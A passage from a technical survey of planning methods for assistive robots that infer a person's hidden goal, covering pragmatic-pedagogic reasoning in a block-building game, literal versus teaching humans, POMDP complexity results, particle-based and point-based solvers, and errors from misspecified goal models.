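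Across 30 problems, the method gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from movements alone. In one problem, the person asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two. The robot picks the door that leads to two of the possible gems, which is the kind of choice QMDP makes well. But the robot had no way to ask which door the person meant, so the tests couldn't show QMDP's main weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant that asks questions would need to plan over its future beliefs.

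Both groups also had to stop the robot from treating its own behaviour as evidence. If the arm moves towards the cup and then counts that movement as the person's, it becomes more confident about a goal it already favoured. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a robot that has done nothing so far concludes that the person must want something that requires no help.

### Two shapes and four levels of reasoning

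In these systems, unlike in the cooking games, the person isn't trying to teach. Games with a teacher are much harder to solve, even with the modified backup. Fisac and colleagues acknowledged that their reduction to a modified POMDP did not make the problem tractable in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead look for games where a short calculation gives the optimal answer.

Their example is a building task with two possible shapes, each made of four blocks. The person doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces. In each turn the person places a block first, and the robot sees it before placing its own. After the first turn there are two blocks, one on top of the other, which fit either shape. In the second turn, the "low" shape needs two blocks at the side, while the "tall" shape needs one at the side and one on top. (The names are only labels for this explanation.)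 Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one −1:

| Person's block | Robot's block | Reward if the goal is low | Reward if the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

The method builds up a chain of imagined players, each responding to the one before:

- The solitary human builds as if the robot weren't there.
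- The naive robot assumes that it is watching a solitary human, as in ordinary IRL, and updates its belief accordingly.
- The teaching human predicts how the naive robot will respond to each block and chooses the block that leads to the best result.
- The pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching a teaching human.

Only the pragmatic robot's choice is carried out in the real world. Every player except the solitary human, who plans alone, values a pair of actions as if the goal will be known afterwards. This is the QMDP assumption applied to two players.

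### What the naive robot cannot learn

Let b be the robot's initial belief that the person wants the low shape. A perfectly rational solitary human who wants that shape always places a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape needs both a side block and a top block and can start with either, so the model gives each a probability of ½. When the naive robot sees a side block, Bayes' rule gives

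b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest belief in the low shape that the robot can reach. Assuming a less rational person only lowers this limit, because a person who wants the low shape would then sometimes make a mistake. In general, suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and m actions, including those k, are equally good for the other. The limit is then mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

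If b is below 1/3, the limit is below 1/2. The robot then still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it answers a side block with a top block. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain they want the tall shape and adds a side block. Either way the result is the tall shape, so a person who wants the low shape can't get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term.

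The person in this game can't remove a block or say "no". People in the Minecraft study corrected AssistanceZero by breaking blocks. In this game, that kind of correction would give even a naive robot strong evidence. The limit also depends on how the model counts actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat all equivalent side positions as one action. If the model counted four such positions separately, a person who wanted the tall shape would choose a side position four times in five, and the critical prior would rise from 1/3 to 4/9.

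### How teaching removes the limit

Suppose b is 0.2. After a side block, the naive robot's belief in the low shape is 1/3, so it expects 0.67 from adding another side block and 1.33 from adding a top block. The teaching human does not expect it to choose perfectly, but models it as Boltzmann-rational. With β = 1, the robot adds a side block 34% of the time. After a top block it is certain that the goal is tall, and adds a side block 88% of the time. The average rewards for the teaching human are therefore:

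| Person's block | If the goal is low | If the goal is tall |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A solitary human who wants the tall shape has no preference between the two blocks, but a teaching human prefers the top one because it makes the robot less likely to go wrong. If the teaching human is perfectly rational, only someone who wants the low shape will place a block at the side. When the pragmatic robot sees a side block, it therefore becomes certain that the human wants the low shape and adds another. This holds for any b between 0 and 1, because the naive robot always keeps some belief in the low shape after a side block and none after a top block.

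The argument relies on the naive robot's imagined mistakes. If that robot always took its best action and b were 0.2, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did. Either block would then earn 0 for a person who wants the low shape and 2 for one who wants the tall shape, so the teaching human would have no reason to signal. The small chance that the robot responds differently is enough to break these ties.

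### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of responses solves the full game if two conditions hold:

- Each goal has its own best actions for the teaching human, and no action is best for two goals.
- These actions cost nothing, so the pair can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

The person's action identifies the goal, so from then on the robot acts as if it had been told the goal. Signaling doesn't reduce the reward, so the pair earns as much as a fully informed team. No pair of policies can earn more, so these policies are optimal. QMDP assumes the goal will be known after one action, which is normally too optimistic but is true here.

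Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks both conditions and returns either a list matching actions to goals or a report that the game doesn't qualify. Once it has the values for each known goal, its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. In the cooking games, by comparison, the coordinator's number of actions grew exponentially with the number of recipes.

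Few games meet these conditions. Every goal needs at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than human actions. The Minecraft game has thousands of actions and about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, which rules it out. The paperclip game also fails, because the person can make only three things but θ has infinitely many values, and because she gives up 0.02 of reward to send her signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

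The proof also takes the limit in which the person is perfectly rational. A person who answers a question correctly 85% of the time, as in the drinks problem, can't show for certain what they want in one step.

### The block-building experiment

The paper's experiment compares the naive and pragmatic robots in the two-shape game after the person places a side block, across priors from 0 to 1 and different levels of human rationality. As the assumed rationality rises, the naive robot's belief levels off at 2b / (1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief passes ½ and approaches 1, even from a prior of 0.01.

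These results are calculations from the model, with no human participants. They confirm the algebra but don't show that people choose blocks this way. The formulas also determine how rational the pragmatic robot must assume the person to be before it will build the low shape. The table uses β = 1 for the imagined naive robot.

| Prior belief in the low shape | Naive robot's highest belief | β the pragmatic robot must assume |
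|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 270 |

When the prior is 0.01, a side block hardly changes the naive robot's behaviour, so a person who wants the tall shape gains only 0.017 by placing a top block instead. The pragmatic robot must assume that the person reliably notices this difference. At a prior of 0.2, making the imagined naive robot more reliable by raising its β from 1 to 10 raises the β required for the person from 2.7 to about 545. A designer can choose these numbers freely, but that doesn't make real people more sensitive.

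### People who aren't teaching

A pragmatic robot reads meaning into every block, including those from a person who meant nothing by them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that this makes it the riskier design. They compare a literal human, who simply pursues the goal, with one who teaches, and pair each with a literal or a pragmatic robot. In any game with a shared reward, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

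1. Teaching human and pragmatic robot
2. Teaching human and literal robot
3. Literal human and literal robot
4. Literal human and pragmatic robot

Each step in the ranking follows from a definition. The pragmatic robot is the best response to the teaching human, so that pair does at least as well as the teaching human with the literal robot. Teaching is an improvement for a human facing the literal robot, so that second pair does at least as well as the literal human with the literal robot. The literal robot is the best response to the literal human, so the literal human does no better with the pragmatic robot, and that pair ranks last.

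The two-shape game shows the size of the effect. Suppose 20% of people want the low shape and the robot's prior is correct. The figures give the share of people who get the right shape, with perfectly rational humans:

| | Naive robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |
| Solitary human | 80% | 60% |

The naive robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot builds the right shape for everyone who teaches, but it misreads the half of solitary humans wanting the tall shape who happen to place the side block first. It does better than the naive robot on average only if more than half of people teach. With a prior of 0.01, about 98% would have to teach.

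The choice of which robot to build therefore depends on how many people teach, not on the ranking alone. Milli and Dragan tested this with data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, and the robot had to infer which from the person's path. Some participants only tried to score points, while others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus for the learner's score.

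As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot had done better with simulated teachers that followed the model exactly, so the problem was how the real teachers differed from the model.

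Part of the difference is that some people didn't teach much even when they had a reason to. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group, while the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with 70% teachers, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the real participants must have departed from the model in other ways too.

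A more accurate model of people doesn't necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan fitted a mixture of literal and teaching behaviour that predicted people's actions much better, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve. In their small example with two goals and three actions, one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but assigns the true goals a lower combined probability (0.125 compared with 0.148). The paper misprints an exponent in the second calculation, but the corrected figure supports its claim. The better predictor's advantage comes from an action that only one goal can produce, so predicting that action more accurately doesn't help the robot tell the goals apart.

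### Easier to steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that control matters as well as accuracy. In their view, a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the result, even if its model of them is wrong, because it responds more strongly to what they do. In the two-shape game with a prior of 0.2, anyone can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing the right block. With the naive robot, the 20% who want the low shape can't get it. The pragmatic robot also relies less on its prior, which helps if the prior is wrong. If 60% of people wanted the low shape but the robot still started at 0.2, the naive robot would satisfy only 40% of all people, and the pragmatic robot would satisfy 80% even if nobody taught.

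This is a good argument about what people could achieve, but it assumes they know what their actions mean to the robot. Someone who wants the tall shape but doesn't know that a side block signals the low one will still get the wrong result. The claim that the advantage holds whether or not the model is accurate also goes further than the proof, which covers only perfectly rational players in games that meet both conditions.

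People in Milli and Dragan's experiment gave demonstrations without seeing what the robot inferred from them, so the experiment couldn't measure how easily people can steer it. The data are stronger evidence about how a robot should interpret people who have had no chance to learn its habits. Someone who used the block-building robot every day might soon discover that a side block produces the low shape. A test of the 2026 claim would need to let people play repeatedly, see what the robot builds and try to change it.

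## What limits each solver when the reward is unknown

The block-building game has two shapes, two placements and one turn, so a short calculation solves it exactly. Other assistants that plan for a hidden goal handle more goals, more actions or longer tasks, but most have weaker guarantees or none.

| Study | Hidden variable | Hypotheses | Machine's actions | Observations | Horizon | Solver | Guarantee |
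|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarski and Fernández Fisac | shape to build | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 turn | one round of best responses | optimal if every goal has its own free signal and the person is perfectly rational |
| Malik and colleagues | recipe | 2 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 8 | mostly 2 turns | exact, PBVI and POMCP, all modified | optimal for the exact version with a perfectly rational person |
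| Javdani and colleagues | object to grasp | 3 | continuous | continuous | one grasp | QMDP | value estimate never too low |
| Nikolaidis and colleagues | type of coworker | 4 | a few box movements | hand movements | one positioning of the box | SARSOP | bounds on the value, given the model |
| Freedman and colleagues | worth of three types of paper, and each conference's mix | 1,331 for the worth alone, at 11 levels each | 6 | 9 | about 100 days (γ = 0.99) | POMCPOW | none proved for this solver |
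| Laidlaw and colleagues | house to build | about 10⁴⁰⁰ | over 20,000 | the person's actions | hundreds of steps | AssistanceZero | none |

Only the two cases with the shortest horizons have a proof of optimal play, and both proofs assume the person never makes a mistake.

### The worst case

Complexity theorists usually study planning by asking whether any policy earns at least a given reward on average. If the assistant knows the goal and can see the state of the world, it faces an ordinary MDP. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that algorithms can solve MDPs in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

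For a POMDP with a finite horizon, the question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class, and most researchers believe that such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. (The result assumes that the horizon is not much longer than the description of the problem.)

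With an infinite horizon, the question is undecidable, as Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999. No program can answer it correctly for every POMDP, however long it runs. A planner can still approximate the optimal value when rewards are discounted. In the tea-or-coffee problem, everything that happens after step h is worth at most 400 × 0.95ʰ, so planning 207 steps ahead gives the optimal value to within 0.01. Whether the exact value reaches the target remains undecidable, because the two can be arbitrarily close. Without discounting, a planner can't cut off the future like this.

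In an assistance problem, unlike a general POMDP, only the goal is hidden and it never changes. Fern and colleagues prove that the finite-horizon problem is still PSPACE-complete, even if the world itself is deterministic. Their proof turns logical formulas into assistance problems. For example, the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" becomes a problem in which the person sets x to true or false by tossing a coin, and the assistant then sets y. The person's hidden goal is one of the two bracketed clauses, and the reward is 1 if that clause turns out true. The assistant can guarantee a reward of 1 by always making y the opposite of x. In general, deciding whether the assistant can guarantee the reward is as hard as deciding whether the formula is true.

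General POMDPs with deterministic dynamics are only NP-complete, which is thought to be easier. The hidden-goal version is harder because the person may act at random, which takes the place of random dynamics.

The person in this proof tosses the same coins whatever the goal is, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal by watching. Fern and colleagues call these problems "quite pathological" compared with realistic ones, where people's actions often reveal the goal quickly. Their theorem also covers only finite horizons, so it doesn't show that the infinite-horizon question is undecidable when only the goal is hidden.

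They also study a narrower problem in which the assistant offers to help with one action before each of the person's moves, such as opening a door or suggesting a shortcut to a folder. If the action suits the goal, the person accepts it and the assistant earns a reward of 1. If not, the person carries on as before and nothing is lost. Optimal planning is PSPACE-complete here too, but a simple rule does well. The assistant offers the action that suits the goals with the greatest total prior probability, counting only goals it has not yet ruled out.

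Each refusal rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. If the offered action suited goals with at least half of that probability, the refusal rules them out. Otherwise, no action suited half, and the action the person chooses instead rules out every goal it doesn't suit. So the person refuses at most log₂(1/p) times, where p is the prior probability of the true goal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, that is at most 10 refusals, and with a billion, at most 30. In some problems, no policy can average fewer refusals than half that bound.

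This result is much better than the complexity class suggests, and the rule needs no lookahead. But the result limits the number of mistakes and not the computing time. The assistant may still have to add up the probabilities of a billion goals before each offer. The result also assumes that wrong offers are harmless, so it doesn't cover cases like serving someone the wrong drink.

Worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm is likely to solve every problem in a class, but they don't measure how hard a particular kitchen problem is. Hsu and colleagues' covering numbers come closer to measuring this, because they depend on which beliefs can arise in that problem.

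### From ten preferences to thirty

Suppose θ records the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about what a person likes. Then θ has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. With thirty questions, it has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

In the mixed-observability form that SARSOP uses, an α-vector has one entry for each value of θ. At 8 bytes per entry, a vector takes up 8 kilobytes with ten preferences and 8.6 gigabytes with thirty. A plan for 1,000 visible states with 100 vectors each would need about 0.8 gigabytes with ten preferences and 860 terabytes with thirty.

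*Motion Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Long Time Horizons* (Kurniawati, Du and colleagues, 2009) puts the limit of the fastest point-based solvers at around 100,000 states. Without the mixed-observability form, ten preferences would reach that limit in a world with only 98 visible states.

The number of beliefs also grows with the number of preferences. Suppose the assistant asks about each preference once, in a fixed order, and the person always answers truthfully. The assistant can then pass through 2,047 different beliefs with ten preferences and about 2.1 billion with thirty. Perseus used 10,000 sampled beliefs for its largest benchmark, which would cover every belief in the first case but fewer than one in 200,000 in the second. One belief also cannot represent its neighbours, because the assistant is certain of θ after the last answer, and beliefs that put all their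 probability on different values of θ are as far apart as two beliefs can be.

Structure in the problem can remove most of this growth. The assistant can track thirty probabilities instead of a billion if the preferences are independent, each answer concerns only one of them, and the reward is a sum with one term per preference. AssistanceZero benefits from such a reward, which is summed over the blocks of the house.

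A single observation can make independent preferences dependent. Suppose a traveller may or may not care whether a hotel is quiet and whether it is central, with all four combinations equally likely. She pays extra for a hotel that is both, which rules out her caring about neither. The probability of each preference rises to 2/3. Multiplying the separate probabilities would now give a 1/9 chance that she cares about neither, even though her choice ruled that out. People's choices often involve several preferences at once, so an assistant that learns by watching will run into this problem more often than one that asks narrow questions.

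### Hypotheses that particles lose

In POMCP, a hypothesis without a particle has zero probability. With 1,000 particles and a prior probability of 0.001 for the true goal, the chance that no particle contains that goal is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 particles. With thirty yes-or-no preferences and all combinations equally likely, 1,000 particles include the true combination about once in a million attempts.

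Later updates can also lose a goal that was in the first sample, because POMCP fills each new set of particles by drawing at random from the old one. Suppose one particle in 1,000 has the true goal, and the observation is equally likely under every goal. Bayes' rule would leave the belief unchanged. But each new particle has a 0.1% chance of being a copy of the particle with the true goal, so the update has a 37% chance of losing that goal. After ten such updates, the chance that it has disappeared is 84%. Informative observations help, but even if each one doubles the expected number of copies, the chance of losing the goal at some point is still about 20%.

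Once none of POMCP's particles has a particular value of the reward parameter θ, simulation can't bring that value back, because θ never changes. This is less of a problem when a robot tracks its own position, because its movements are uncertain and the simulator keeps spreading the particles out.

Reinvigoration, which randomly alters some of the particles, works well for estimating a position, since a particle that is a centimetre off fits the sensor readings almost as well as one in the right place. With discrete goals, there is often no similar goal that fits the evidence almost as well. If each update replaces 1% of 1,000 particles with goals chosen at random from 1,024, it has about a 1% chance of restoring a particular missing goal. The restored goal has only one particle, which the next update may lose. The other new particles mostly contain goals that the evidence had ruled out,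 so the assistant acts as if the person might have changed their mind.

With yes-or-no preferences, the program can at least make a small change to a particle by flipping one preference. But if the best surviving particle is wrong about three of thirty preferences, only one in ten possible flips improves it, and it takes three correct flips to fix it completely. A more reliable method uses πᴴ to check each new particle against everything the person has done so far. This takes longer as the history grows, and the program still needs a way to propose good candidates.

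With 1,024 goals, the assistant doesn't need particles to represent its belief. It can store a probability for each goal and update them all exactly, while POMCP uses samples only for its search. Particles become essential when there are too many goals to list, which is also when a goal that has lost all its particles is hardest to replace.

### Actions, observations and horizon

Increasing the number of actions hurts POMCP first, because it tries every action at each new node. Point-based solvers also consider every action, but their computing time per backup grows only linearly with the number of actions, and Perseus can try a random selection instead. In the cooking games, the coordinator had |A_H|^|Θ| decision rules to choose from, which was too many for every kind of standard solver.

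Exact value iteration scales worst with the number of possible observations, because its computation grows exponentially with that number. Point-based solvers avoid this growth but still need a finite list of observations and a probability for each. POMCP doesn't need the list, but its search tree stops getting deeper if simulated observations never repeat, which is why POMCPOW uses progressive widening. An assistant that talks with people is an extreme case of this problem, since two simulated users will rarely phrase a request in the same words.

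A longer horizon hurts Perseus most when the useful beliefs lie at the end of a particular sequence of actions, because random exploration rarely completes it. POMCP can fail for a similar reason when its rollouts don't reach the reward. SARSOP does better because its upper bound guides it towards promising actions it has not yet explored. But no solver can search a whole tree of (|A| × |O|)ʰ beliefs, where h is the number of steps. With five actions and five observations, there are about 10 million beliefs for five steps and 95 trillion for ten.

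Kurniawati, Du and colleagues shorten the search with Milestone Guided Sampling, a solver that treats whole sequences of actions as single choices. It samples some states as milestones, connects them with action sequences, and builds its belief tree from those sequences. If each milestone connects to d others by sequences of length ℓ, the tree has at most on the order of d^(h/ℓ) × |O|^h nodes. In the ten-step example, setting both d and ℓ to 5 reduces the tree from 95 trillion nodes to about 240 million.

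The factor |O|ʰ remains because the robot can still receive any observation at every step. In an assistance problem, the observations are the person's actions, so this method alone helps an assistant that must watch someone closely less than it helps a robot that can drive for ten steps without learning anything.

### Planning hundreds of steps ahead

Liang and colleagues use a similar idea in their 2026 online solver, ROP-RAS3. At each new node in the search tree, the solver samples a state from the belief and picks a target, such as a possible goal or a place where the robot can get information. A fast motion planner then finds a path to the target, sometimes within microseconds, by checking many positions at once. The search treats the whole path as a single choice.

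The second change is to the backup. Instead of taking the best action's value, the solver averages over actions drawn from a reference policy π̄:

V(b) = (1/η) × log Σₐ π̄(a | b) × exp(η × Q(b, a))

A larger η gives more weight to the best actions. The formula follows from penalizing policies that differ from the reference, and it lets the solver estimate V from a sample of actions. Liang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the algorithm converges at a rate that depends on the number of actions sampled rather than the number available.

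The table shows how often each method succeeded in 30 runs per task. The reference policy in the third column follows the planned paths without considering future observations.

| Task | POMCP | POMCP with the same paths | Reference policy alone | ROP-RAS3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, at least 100 steps | 0% | 0% | 43% | 90% |
| Arm with an unknown target position | – | 77% | 10% | 100% |
| Taking a can from a crowded shelf | – | 10% | 10% | 70% |

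The shelf task has the longest planning horizon, although the paper gives it as 1,500 steps in one place and 3,000 in another. ROP-RAS3 needed only 100 simulations and about nine seconds of planning per decision. POMCP with the same paths took longer and succeeded much less often, so good action sequences alone were not enough.

Success on the shelf task depended largely on how the solver chose its targets. The best version headed for the goal when the robot was fairly certain of the state and for informative places when it wasn't. A version that ignored the robot's uncertainty succeeded only 23% of the time, even with three times as many simulations. A designer therefore has to tell the solver where information is available. This is straightforward for landmarks or a light, but harder when the information comes from a person's reaction to an unfinished meal.

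The task with an unknown target position comes closest to learning a goal. The arm makes a detour to a light that reveals the target's position. But the arm gets this information from a sensor, and none of the experiments includes a person whose preferences the robot has to infer.

The penalty also changes which policy is best. Suppose the reference policy in the drinks problem is equally likely to ask, serve tea or serve coffee, and η is 0.2, the value Liang and colleagues use. With the optimal action values of 5.41, −5 and −5, the formula gives the starting belief a value of 1.03, and the resulting policy asks only 80% of the time. In tasks with rewards in the hundreds, the same η makes the penalty almost negligible. The choice of η must therefore depend on the scale of the rewards, which may be unknown when the reward is unknown.

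### Goals proposed by a language model

A language model can suggest goals that a programmer didn't list. Tang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Tru-POMDP*, use one to plan for a kitchen robot that receives vague instructions, such as a request to get the kitchen ready for a party. The model answers three questions in turn:

1. Which sets of objects might the person want moved?
2. Where should each of those objects go?
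3. Where might the ones that aren't visible be now?

Each combination of answers becomes a particle, weighted by the model's stated confidence. The robot then plans with DESPOT, using 30 scenarios. Tang and colleagues had another language model write the default policy in advance as a short program, so the search doesn't have to call a language model thousands of times.

When the robot opens a cupboard, Tru-POMDP removes every particle that predicted different contents. If the total weight of the remaining particles falls below 0.3, the language model proposes new hypotheses. For example, if the remaining weight is 0.2, Bayes' rule would raise it to 1, since no other hypothesis on the list fits. Tru-POMDP instead leaves it at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to the new proposals. In effect, it treats a run of failed predictions as evidence that the list was incomplete, so it can recover a goal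 that was missing at the start.

Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens, where up to 29 storage spaces were closed at the start. When a task involved at least three unknown objects, two standard language-model agents succeeded less than 20% of the time, and versions with more detailed instructions reached about 40%. Tru-POMDP did better than all of them, though its success rates appear only in a chart. An earlier method that called the language model during the search exceeded the ten-minute limit on every task.

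The results were substantially worse when the robot planned for only the most likely hypothesis, and worse still when it asked the model for all hypotheses in one step instead of through three separate questions. Without the Bayesian filter, planning took up to three times as long because the robot had to request new hypotheses at every step.

These results assume that the robot sees the contents of open spaces perfectly and that its actions always work. With noisy observations, the 0.3 threshold would need to change. If a person has 20 equally likely next actions, even a perfect model gives the observed one a probability of only 0.05, so the robot would keep discarding good hypotheses.

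The robot also gets more feedback about the goal than most assistants do. Its prompt lists arrangements that have failed and objects that a person has confirmed are in the right place. It can't ask questions, and its filter doesn't use the person's actions as evidence. GPT-4o wrote the tasks and their accepted solutions, and another language model, GPT-4.1, proposed the hypotheses, so the proposals may match these goals better than they would match real people's wishes.

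REVOIR asks questions but looks only one question ahead, whereas Tru-POMDP searches up to 20 steps ahead. Neither method guarantees that the proposed goals include the true one.

### Errors that more computing cannot remove

More computation can fix some of these problems. POMCP's value estimates become more accurate with more simulations, SARSOP narrows the gap between its bounds with more time, and a larger set of particles is less likely to miss a goal. But more computation helps only if the solver is converging to the right answer. QMDP assigns no value to the information gained by asking a question, however long it runs, and ROP-RAS3 converges to the best policy for the penalized problem rather than the original one.

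A solver can find the optimal policy for its model and still act badly if the model omits what the person wants. Suppose a guest wants water, but Θ contains only tea and coffee. When the assistant asks, the guest names one of the two at random. An optimal planner asks until the guest has named one drink two more times than the other, which takes four questions on average, then serves that drink with 97% confidence. If a guest who wants water values either drink at −20, the policy's true value is −20, compared with a predicted 5.41. Perseus, SARSOP and POMCP would all approach this policy as their approximations improved.

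Fern and colleagues' limit on refusals grows slowly as the prior probability of the person's true goal shrinks. If the assistant gives that goal a probability of one in a thousand, the person refuses at most nine offers. At one in a million the limit is 19, and at zero there is no limit. Averaged over people's true goals, the loss from a wrong prior is at most the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the true distribution and the assumed one. Giving the true goal a low probability therefore does little harm in this setting, but leaving it out can do a great deal.

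Adding water to Θ would help the assistant above. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1 for water and 0.45 each for tea and coffee. If the guest says "tea" and then "coffee", the probability of water rises to 0.18. If the next two answers also disagree with each other, it rises to 0.30. Without water in Θ, the same answers would leave the assistant at 0.5 for each drink, with no sign that anything was wrong.

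Designers can't list everything a person might want, so a robot needs a way to handle cases where none of its hypotheses fits. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such cases out of their analysis, but suggest that a robot that saw a block placed far from the others would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. This works if the strange action is unlikely under every hypothesis. It wouldn't help with the guest who wants water, because both possible answers are ordinary and neither would make the robot lose confidence.

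Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared QMDP with a robot that picks one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for it. QMDP was safer when the plan for the most likely goal would have made another goal unreachable. But in a problem where the robot had inferred the wrong goal, the random method sometimes helped the person while QMDP failed, because a planner that makes the best use of its belief also follows that belief's errors more closely.

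A wrong model of the person can be easier to detect than a missing goal. The drinks assistant always asks at least two questions. If people answer correctly 85% of the time, their first two answers should agree in 74.5% of conversations. If the real accuracy is 60%, they should agree in only 52%. After 100 conversations, the difference would be about five times the standard error, so a designer could see that the model was wrong even though the assistant reported 97% confidence every time. The check wouldn't catch guests who always say "tea" to be polite, because their answers always agree.

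Another option is to include the model of the person in the hidden state, so that the planner learns it too. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2017) does this for a POMDP with unknown transition and observation probabilities. Each particle contains a state and a table that counts how often each outcome has followed each action. The planner can then weigh what an action would reveal about the model when deciding whether to take it. This turns part of the model error into computational error, which more simulations can reduce.

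For a problem with 10,000 states, five actions and five observations, each table has about 500 million entries. Katt and colleagues avoid copying the whole table for every simulation, either by storing only the entries that have changed or by drawing one complete model at the start and using it throughout. They prove that these shortcuts lead to the same solution in the limit. They also warn that the agent may never learn the true model, because it doesn't see the states it needs to count.

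The method assumes the reward is known. If both the reward and the person's reliability are unknown, the same behaviour can have two explanations. Someone who says "tea" 85% of the time may want tea and usually answer correctly, or want coffee and usually answer wrongly. If the prior treats accuracies of 85% and 15% as equally plausible, every sequence of answers is equally likely for a tea drinker and a coffee drinker. The belief in tea then stays at 0.5 however many questions the assistant asks. To learn which drink the person wants, the assistant has to assume in advance that people usually answer correctly, or find other evidence, such as whether they drink the tea.
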